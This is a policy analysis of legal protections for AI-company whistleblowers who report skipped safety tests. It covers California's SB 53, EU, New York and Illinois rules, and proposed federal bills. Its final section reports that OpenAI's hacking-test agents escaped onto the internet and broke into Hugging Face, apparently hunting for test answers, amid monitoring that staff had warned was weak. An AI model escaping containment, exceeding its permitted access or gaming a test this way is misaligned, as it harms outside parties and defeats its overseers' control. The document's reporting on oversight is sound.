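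Out of Control argues the opposite, that the protections are too strong. It says an employee facing dismissal could file a weak whistleblower claim, win a quick court order and delay the dismissal for months. That risk is real, but the post doesn't mention that an order can't stop a company from dismissing someone for conduct unrelated to the claim. The post also expects lawyers to use the quarterly reports to directors as evidence in unrelated lawsuits, so that companies would write them carefully and reveal little. That could well weaken the channel, but an investigator would still want a record that directors knew about a skipped test.

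### Penalties and the Attorney General

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for a company violating its own safety framework, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement or failing to report an incident. LawAI finds that these penalties do not cover retaliation against whistleblowers, which instead falls under the ordinary Labor Code fine of at most $10,000. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* describes that fine as applying per employee for each violation. A company that skipped a test its framework required could therefore face up to $1 million for the breach and up to $10,000 for firing the employee who exposed it.

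The $10,000 fine won't deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit might, because a senior engineer could seek reinstatement, along with lost pay and perhaps equity worth far more than the fine. But she has to bring the suit herself and bear the strain of it. The $1 million maximum penalty, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, is not much of a threat to a large developer either.

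LawAI also doubts that reports will lead to action. If an employee reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal authority has clear jurisdiction. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change anything. Reports that a company broke its own safety framework are more likely to lead to action, because the Attorney General can sue. But he isn't obliged to, and nobody else can, including the employee who made the report.

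In an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey that Ganz and Koch cite, every respondent from a frontier lab was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually skeptical. They also report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert panel's report, told the state politics news organisation CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies' resources.

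The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an early test of the state's powers. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation anyway, and California sued OpenAI in November. Bonta's willingness to act is encouraging for potential whistleblowers, although OpenAI and the investigators it had invited in had already made the main facts public.

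OpenAI then called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had earlier opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The legislative session ended little more than a week later, on August 31, and no amendment appears to have passed. Newsom did sign two other bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognized system for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Auditors could eventually catch some of the breaches that SB 53 now leaves to insiders.

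### Reports made so far

No whistleblower report under SB 53 appears to have become public, but some may have been made, since the reports are confidential and the state has not yet had to count them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that his office has reviewed. The law doesn't explicitly require him to publish it, though a report to the Legislature is unlikely to stay private for long. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar report on critical safety incidents.

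The Attorney General's required count includes only reports that covered employees make under the new provisions, so it could leave out an engineer outside the safety teams who reported a broken framework under section 1102.5. It also won't include reports to federal authorities or those that a company resolved internally. A low count could mean that companies are keeping their promises, that employees are using other channels, or that they are afraid to report.

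## Reporting rules in the European Union, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 does not protect contractors or people who go to the press. The European Union's rules go further on both points, and New York's go further on contractors. Illinois copied most of California's protections and added a yearly independent audit, which could find a skipped test without any insider taking a risk. The table shows how each would treat the tester whose company, a large frontier developer, skipped the biological weapons test promised in its framework. No court appears to have applied any of these rules to a broken AI safety pledge.

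| | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the skipped test as a breach of law | Covered since August 2, 2026 | Covered from January 1, 2027 | Covered from January 1, 2028 |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Going to a journalist | Covered in some circumstances | Not covered | Possibly covered |

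### When a skipped test breaks EU law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The tester would rely on the national law that implements it, such as Ireland's or France's. The directive has covered violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2, 2026. Before then, the European Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a violation had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

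Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. Unlike SB 53, the Act does not make a company's own framework binding. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it covers models that SB 53 may miss.

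The tester's report therefore qualifies if the skipped test was part of the evaluation that Article 55 requires. She would have a strong case if the test was the only biological weapons test planned for a powerful new model, and a weaker one if another team had run something similar. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions, and it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach even if it is not strictly unlawful.

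The directive does not protect reports of danger alone, but this matters less than it would in California. A company that knowingly released a model able to help with a biological weapon would probably have breached its duty to reduce the risk, and an employee could report that breach.

### What signing the code of practice changes

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write and follow a safety framework and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model's risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

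Breaking the code does not itself violate the AI Act, so the tester's report must still concern a legal duty, such as the duty to evaluate the model. But the code makes it easier to say what that duty requires. At Anthropic, she could point out that the company had chosen the code as its way of complying and then not followed it. At Meta, she would have to argue from the general wording of Article 55, and the company could reply that it had evaluated the model by other adequate means. Courts have not yet decided how much weight to give a broken code commitment.

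Signing could also lead to a second breach. If the company's report to the AI Office stated that it had completed the test, the tester could report that the company had misled a regulator, which is easier to prove than an inadequate evaluation.

### Who the directive protects

The directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. It covers employees, contractors, people working for subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. A freelancer hired to probe a company's models would qualify, and a tester at an outside evaluator under contract to the company probably would too.

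It also covers "facilitators", people who confidentially help a whistleblower in a work-related setting, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI counts the lack of protection for family members among SB 53's weaknesses, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the AI industry. A tester who is willing to risk her own job might still keep quiet to protect her husband's.

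Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for other good reasons. A non-disclosure agreement does not make her liable if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Companies also can't use an arbitration agreement signed in advance to limit her rights, although SB 53 allows this.

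### The AI Office's reporting channel

The tester can report to her company, to a national authority or directly to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Office opened a dedicated channel at the end of November 2025. It is meant for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists breaches of the duties on general-purpose models among the subjects on which it accepts reports.

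A whistleblower can submit documents in any official EU language without giving her name. The Office can then ask her questions through a secure inbox, where she can also follow the progress of her report while remaining anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This helps when the report concerns a skipped test, since an investigator will probably need to ask which records to request. Members of the public must identify themselves to use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

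Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on what its AI Office learns by demanding documents from companies and fining them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The main limit is geography, because most of the people who test frontier models work in California or in London, which is outside the EU. A tester in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but if her employer fired her, she would probably have to rely on California law. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign authorities, and it is unclear whether a European agency counts as a government agency under section 1102.5.

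### When a European tester may go to the press

Article 15 of the directive lets a whistleblower go public if she first reported to the authorities, whether or not she also told the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, but an authority can extend it to six in justified cases. The signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter did not specify how long an employee should wait before deciding that a process had failed, and these deadlines are one possible answer.

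She may also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The same applies if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because the company might destroy the evidence.

A skipped test rarely proves danger, so a tester would be safer waiting for the response deadline to pass. Even waiting may not protect her if she reported only to the AI Office, because the directive sets deadlines for companies and national authorities. Whether silence from an EU body has the same effect is untested, so a cautious tester would also report to a national authority.

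### New York's Labor Law

New York relies on a general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, which the state expanded in January 2022. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022), the law covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report, or threaten to report, to a supervisor or a public body. They must reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough, which is a much lower threshold than SB 53 sets.

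Until the end of 2026, the tester would have to describe the skipped test as a danger, unless she could identify a law the company had broken. She could argue that releasing an unchecked model is dangerous in itself, but her lawyer might struggle to show that an unmeasured danger was "specific".

This changes on January 1, 2027, when New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, as in California. Skipping a test promised in the framework will then violate state law, and section 740 will protect employees and contractors who report it. They should normally make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to the authorities. Exceptions include cases where they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows about the problem and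 won't fix it, which will often be true if managers ordered the test skipped.

Section 740 also offers stronger remedies than California's new section specifies. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists compensation for future lost earnings, punitive damages, a $10,000 civil penalty, the right to a jury trial and a two-year deadline to sue.

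### What the RAISE Act lost

The RAISE Act included a whistleblower section when legislators introduced it in March 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have protected employees, contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. They could have reported to the developer or the state attorney general.

Legislators removed the section before they passed the bill that June. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, explained that his office believed the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), dates the removal to the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, but the section had been gone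 for months by then.

For broken pledges, Bores was largely right. The deleted section protected people who had reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities created a serious risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not mention breaches of the company's safety protocol. A tester who knew only that the company had skipped a test might have had no claim under the deleted section, but she will have one under section 740.

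New York did lose some protection when the section was deleted. The section covered unpaid advisers and would have barred companies from preventing disclosures as well as punishing them. The ban on preventing disclosures could have applied to restrictive contracts like the ones at issue in the 2024 OpenAI complaint. Unlike SB 53, the final act doesn't require an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also never mentions whistleblowers, so staff may not realise that a general labor law protects them. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* accurately lists "the absence of whistleblower protections" among the act's differences from California's, but this could mislead an employee who read no further, because the act expressly preserves rights under other laws.

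### Illinois SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act repeats much of SB 53. Covered employees may report violations and catastrophic risks to the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

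In Illinois, the duty to write and follow a framework begins only on January 1, 2028. If a company skips a promised test in 2027, an employee may have no violation to report unless the company also makes a false statement about it, which the law forbids from the start.

Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act, which could turn out to be the more important change. The new clause forbids an employer to retaliate against any employee "for disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of the AI law. Unlike the Act's older clauses on reporting illegal or dangerous conduct, it doesn't specify who must receive the report, such as a government agency, a court or a supervisor. Read literally, it would protect a tester who told a newspaper in 2028 that her company had broken its framework.

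An employee would be unwise to rely on that reading before a court has endorsed it. A company could argue that legislators did not mean for a single sentence to permit leaks to the press, or that the clause covers only actual violations, which would leave an employee who turned out to be wrong unprotected. Even if she won on both points, she might face a claim under federal trade-secret law.

The general act also protects good-faith reports to the authorities about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. But both Illinois laws protect employees, and neither the AI law nor the new clause mentions independent contractors. The AI law's exemption from public-records requests also mistakenly refers to covered employees' reports "under Section 30", when those reports come under Section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but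 a whistleblower might not want to rely on that.

### What the audits could find

Legislators in California and New York dropped independent audits from their bills, but Illinois kept them. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings.

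Suppose the company skips the biological weapons test in March 2028 and the auditor arrives that autumn. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and all other materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. Comparing the promised tests with the recorded ones should reveal the missing one. The auditor must then describe any "material" deviation and the company's reasons for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which would reveal the breach without any employee having to risk their job.

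The audit would work less well if the company had rushed the test and recorded it as complete. The records would look normal, and only the people who ran the test might know how little they had done. The auditor also has to judge whether the company "substantially" complied, which leaves room to treat one omission as minor. An audit months after a release can't prevent it, whereas an insider can raise the alarm the same day.

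Audits are therefore more likely to support insiders than to replace them. A tester who tells the Attorney General about the missing test gives the state a specific claim that the auditor's findings may later confirm. She could also tell the auditor where to look, since the new clause in the Whistleblower Act doesn't restrict who may receive a report, though this too is untested. If she reads in the published summary that the company kept to its framework and knows otherwise, she can infer that the auditor missed something or that the company misled the auditor.

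The audit could also help staff outside Illinois. A tester in San Francisco probably can't use Illinois's whistleblower law, but the auditor examines the company's compliance wherever its engineers work. California's Attorney General can read the published result, and a deviation from the framework in Illinois may well violate SB 53 too.

Regulators may not see everything an auditor found. New York's 2025 bill would have given its attorney general the unredacted audit report on request, but the Illinois law gives officials access to a version "with redactions". The company can remove trade secrets and security details, though it must describe and justify what it removes. If those details include the name of a skipped test, the Illinois attorney general may need an insider to explain what is missing.

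## Proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers

A tester who reports a skipped safety test has different rights in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, and in many other states has none unless the company broke a law. Members of Congress have proposed three measures to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), and in June 2026 he offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That month two House members released a draft of a much larger AI bill with its own whistleblower section. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

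### What Grassley's bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them. Unlike California's SB 53, it sets no minimum for revenue or computing power. A contractor hired to probe models for dangerous behavior would have the same rights as a staff engineer, and so would someone at a startup too small to be covered by SB 53.

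The bill protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

- a violation of any federal law or regulation connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Congress borrowed the words "substantial and specific" from the 1989 law that protects federal civil servants. Judges applying that law consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), they have not required a catastrophe. A danger to ten people could qualify, though it would fall far below SB 53's threshold.

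The second subject is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The employee does not have to show that the lapse broke a law, endangered anyone or led to a theft. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the House version, told the government technology news site MeriTalk that protecting people who report such weaknesses is "a matter of national security".

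An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if her belief was reasonable. She can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. She can also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill does not protect reports to journalists.

### From the Labor Department to federal court

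If the company fired a whistleblower, she would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, which would handle the case under rules written for airline workers. As under SB 53, she would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, and she had not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

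An employee could lose her chance to sue by overlooking the shortest deadline. The bill sets limits for going to court of six years after the retaliation and three years after she learns the key facts. But she must first complain to the department, and the airline rules allow only 90 days for that.

A whistleblower who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first, which SB 53 allows.

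### Whether a broken pledge would be reportable

Breaking a voluntary pledge would not in itself be an AI violation under Grassley's bill. If managers skipped a test for biological weapons risks that they had promised but no law required, the bill's protection for a tester who reported it would depend on what else she knew.

If a quick early test had suggested that the model could help with a weapon, dropping the promised full test might be a failure to respond to a specific danger. If nobody had tested the model at all, the whistleblower would have little evidence of such a danger. She would have a better case if the company had falsely told investors or customers that it ran the test, because that might be fraud or deception under federal law. The bill would also protect her at a privately held company, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers much less protection.

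Pledges about security are the best covered. If a company promised to keep a model's weights on isolated servers and then left copies on ordinary laptops, an employee could report the lapse even if no law required the isolation.

The bill offers weak protection where states have made safety pledges binding. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates California law, but the bill covers only violations of federal law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose extending the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Their paper comes from two groups that support the bill, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.

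Luskin proposes a more direct solution in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. She would expand the definition of an AI violation to include a company's failure to follow its own safety and security protocols. She says this would have covered many of the concerns that employees have taken to the press, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. That example is less clear than she suggests, because OpenAI could have argued that its one-week test followed its protocol. Her change would work better when a company skips a test that its protocol names. It would also give companies another reason to write vague protocols.

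### Slow progress in Congress

The bill had bipartisan support from the start. Grassley's cosponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. Coons said he was concerned that tech companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Senator Chris Coons's office, 2025). LawAI traces Republican interest to growing conservative distrust of large technology companies and to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements.

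In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill. Cassidy chairs the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over it. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the groups included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, Encode AI, Public Knowledge and the National Decency Coalition. They argued that insiders often disclosed "conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal".

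More than thirty senators belong to a bipartisan whistleblower caucus, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, but the bill has not received a vote. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on an unofficial tracking site, still listed the referral to Cassidy's committee on May 15, 2025 as the latest action. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An earlier bill by Senator Ed Markey, which included some protection for AI whistleblowers, lapsed this way at the end of the previous Congress.

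The defense bill offered a way around the committee because Congress passes one every year. Grassley and Coons filed their proposal as Senate amendment 6115 in June 2026. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them. Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record for June 23 lists several other amendments to the defense bill that the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", which leaves them available for senators to take up later. Amendment 6115 had not been voted on by August, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

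### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released their draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in early June 2026. It would do nationally much of what SB 53 does in California. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and licensed outside auditors would check their compliance. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per day of a violation, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

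Breaking the framework would violate federal law, so the draft would protect an employee or contractor who reported that a company had skipped a test its framework required. This is the draft's main advantage over Grassley's bill in detecting broken pledges. The draft would not cover promises outside the framework, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team or most of the White House accord of September 2026.

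Protection for workers who report dangers that break no law is much less certain. The draft defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it drops the category of security vulnerabilities. However, it also protects any disclosure covered by two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers. A court might apply that danger standard to AI workers, but a company could argue that those paragraphs concern federal employees. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, which favors the narrower reading.

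The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI development. The sponsors argue in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, that the draft would make leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national standards. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Obernolte and Trahan do not appear to have formally introduced it since.

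| | Who may report | Lawful but dangerous conduct | A broken published framework | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Employees and contractors | Covered if the company fails to respond appropriately | Not covered in itself | In committee since May 2025 |
| Amendment 6115 | Employees and contractors | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Not covered in itself | Filed June 2026; awaiting a vote in August |
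| Great American AI Act | Employees and contractors | Unclear | Covered at large frontier developers | Discussion draft |
| SB 53, with California's general law | Any employee for violations; covered employees for dangers | Catastrophic risks only | Covered at large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |

### What advocates want to add

Sayidali and colleagues support all three federal proposals but find three gaps in them, one of which concerns contracts. Under the proposals, a company could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but it could still ask employees to sign one that appeared to forbid reporting. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that broad NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.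 They want a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans silencing agreements. California's SB 53 already goes further than the federal proposals on this point by forbidding contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

Another gap is that the proposals protect people only against the businesses that pay them. Outside evaluators often work with a developer under an unpaid partnership. If an evaluator told the Attorney General that the developer had published only the favorable test results, her own organization could not legally fire her for it, but the developer could end her access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would help detect hidden breaches. They point out that in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects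 employees of a public company's contractors as well as its own.

The third gap is that none of the proposals specifies whether double back pay includes lost shares. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages. For an engineer who earns Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity, and spends a year out of work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted everything but $480,000 to $620,000 if it counted only cash. Sayidali and colleagues want one sentence making it unlawful retaliation to cancel a whistleblower's equity.

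Gitau and colleagues also worry about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which the civil service law does not contain. An employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as proof that she had nothing to report. The reasonable-belief standard helps, because she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, but a tester often does not know what managers did after she raised a concern. A company that fixed the danger promptly may deserve leniency, but it could make that argument to the regulator without the employee losing her protection.

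Some of their other proposals would protect whistleblowers sooner. A court could order a company to keep an employee in her job while the case continued, as California already allows. A foreign researcher whose visa was at risk because of retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. They would also fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for retaliation. Public disclosure of unclassified information would be protected when official channels had failed or the danger was imminent.

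### The case against

The most serious concern is trade secrets and security. Under Grassley's bill, an employee could give details of an unreleased model to any member of Congress or any law enforcement agency, even if the recipient could not store them safely. A report on a security vulnerability might show how to steal the model. The bill does not require recipients to keep reports confidential, but the Great American AI Act would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to limit access to safety incident reports to staff who need them.

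Sending sensitive details to an office like that would be safer, as long as employees could still turn to Congress if the office ignored them. The bill also limits the risk by giving no protection to someone who tells a newspaper or a rival. But it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company could therefore argue that an employee who revealed secrets to warn of a danger that violated no law had broken the law and lost her protection.

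The bill could also encourage opportunistic claims. An employee who expects to be fired could report a vague danger and then call the dismissal retaliation, hoping to win double back pay. The bill's broad definition of AI makes this more likely, since a dispute about hiring software at a supermarket chain could become an AI whistleblower case. Requiring a reasonable belief would exclude some weak claims, but employers would still have to pay to answer them. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punished someone within 90 days of a report. This would help honest whistleblowers with little evidence, but it would also reward an employee who filed a report just before a bad performance review.

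LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on California's expert panel, notes that section 1102.5 already applies to AI companies' employees in California. For them, the bill's protection for reporting violations would mainly add stronger remedies and the ban on forced arbitration. The bill would add much more for contractors, people in states with weaker laws, and anyone reporting a danger that breaks no law.

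One objection to the Great American AI Act is that it would preempt some state laws, whereas Grassley's bill leaves state law alone. The draft exempts state laws of general application, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would remain in force. But SB 53's requirement to follow a framework applies specifically to AI developers, and at least the part on testing before release would probably be preempted. Preemption appears to take effect immediately, while companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, a tester who reported a skipped test might not be reporting a violation of either state or federal rules. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill while opposing federal preemption.

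### Whether whistleblowers would be paid

None of the three proposals would pay whistleblowers awards like those in the SEC's programme. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically grants awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. An employee of an AI company could still seek an SEC award by reporting securities fraud.

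SEC-style awards would also be hard to add to Grassley's bill, because the SEC bases its awards on the penalties it collects and the bill has no penalties. At the SEC's rate of 10 to 30 percent, the maximum penalty for a single SB 53 violation would produce an award of at most $300,000, roughly a year's equity for the median Anthropic engineer. Under the Great American AI Act, a violation lasting 30 days could bring a $30 million penalty and an award of $3 million to $9 million, which might persuade someone with a lot of unvested equity to come forward.

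Awards seem to work in some fields. Luskin reports that whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 percent, of the civil money the United States recovered in fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. But fraud against the government usually leaves invoices and a sum to recover, which a skipped test may not. Awards could also tempt an employee to delay reporting while the daily penalties grew, although the public would benefit most from a report before the model's release. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI programme would need the same power.

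Awards can benefit people who have no job to protect. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC has paid outsiders for years, so a similar programme could reward an unpaid evaluator. As another incentive, Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a whistleblower's unvested equity vest early.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just quit as a researcher at Anthropic after four months, warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He gave up his equity, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct", and another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. The post drew more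 than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

Coxon warned of a danger, but neither Solender nor Reuters mentions a specific pledge that he said either company had broken. Grassley's bill would not have protected his post, because X is not among the permitted recipients. It also would not have protected Hubinger and Marks, who had more to lose because they still worked there. Even if they had written to a senator, a court might have doubted that a general risk of extinction was "specific". The News International reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but he did not tie that estimate to a particular model or decision that an investigator could examine.

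The political reaction was much larger than any the whistleblower bill had drawn in 16 months. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. But a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong."

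Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks" with Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. The News International credits Coxon with bringing the three together, but Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon seems to have drawn attention to a bill already under way. The News International reports that the bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

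Neither Solender nor Reuters mentions whistleblower protection among the lawmakers' responses, but the Cruz bill could change what Grassley's bill covers. If federal law let a regulator order a test, a company that skipped it would be breaking the law, and Grassley's bill would protect a tester who reported it, even if the tester could not prove any danger. Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. Many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI legislation in 2027.

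## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: who revealed what

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored and contained its models during tests. In July, nobody outside the company could judge whether it had, and the evidence came out piece by piece over four months.

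### The order of disclosure

- July 16: Hugging Face, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. It did not yet know which model the agents used, as Security Affairs noted in *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*.
- Later in July: OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported the company's explanation that they had gone looking for the answers to a test.
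- August: A coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to City & State Pennsylvania's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) ordered the company to produce documents.
- August 26: OpenAI published a technical report. METR, an outside evaluator, published its own investigation the same day.
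- Early September: California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, as Politico reported.
- September 29: The New York Times revealed that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack.
- September 30: Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.
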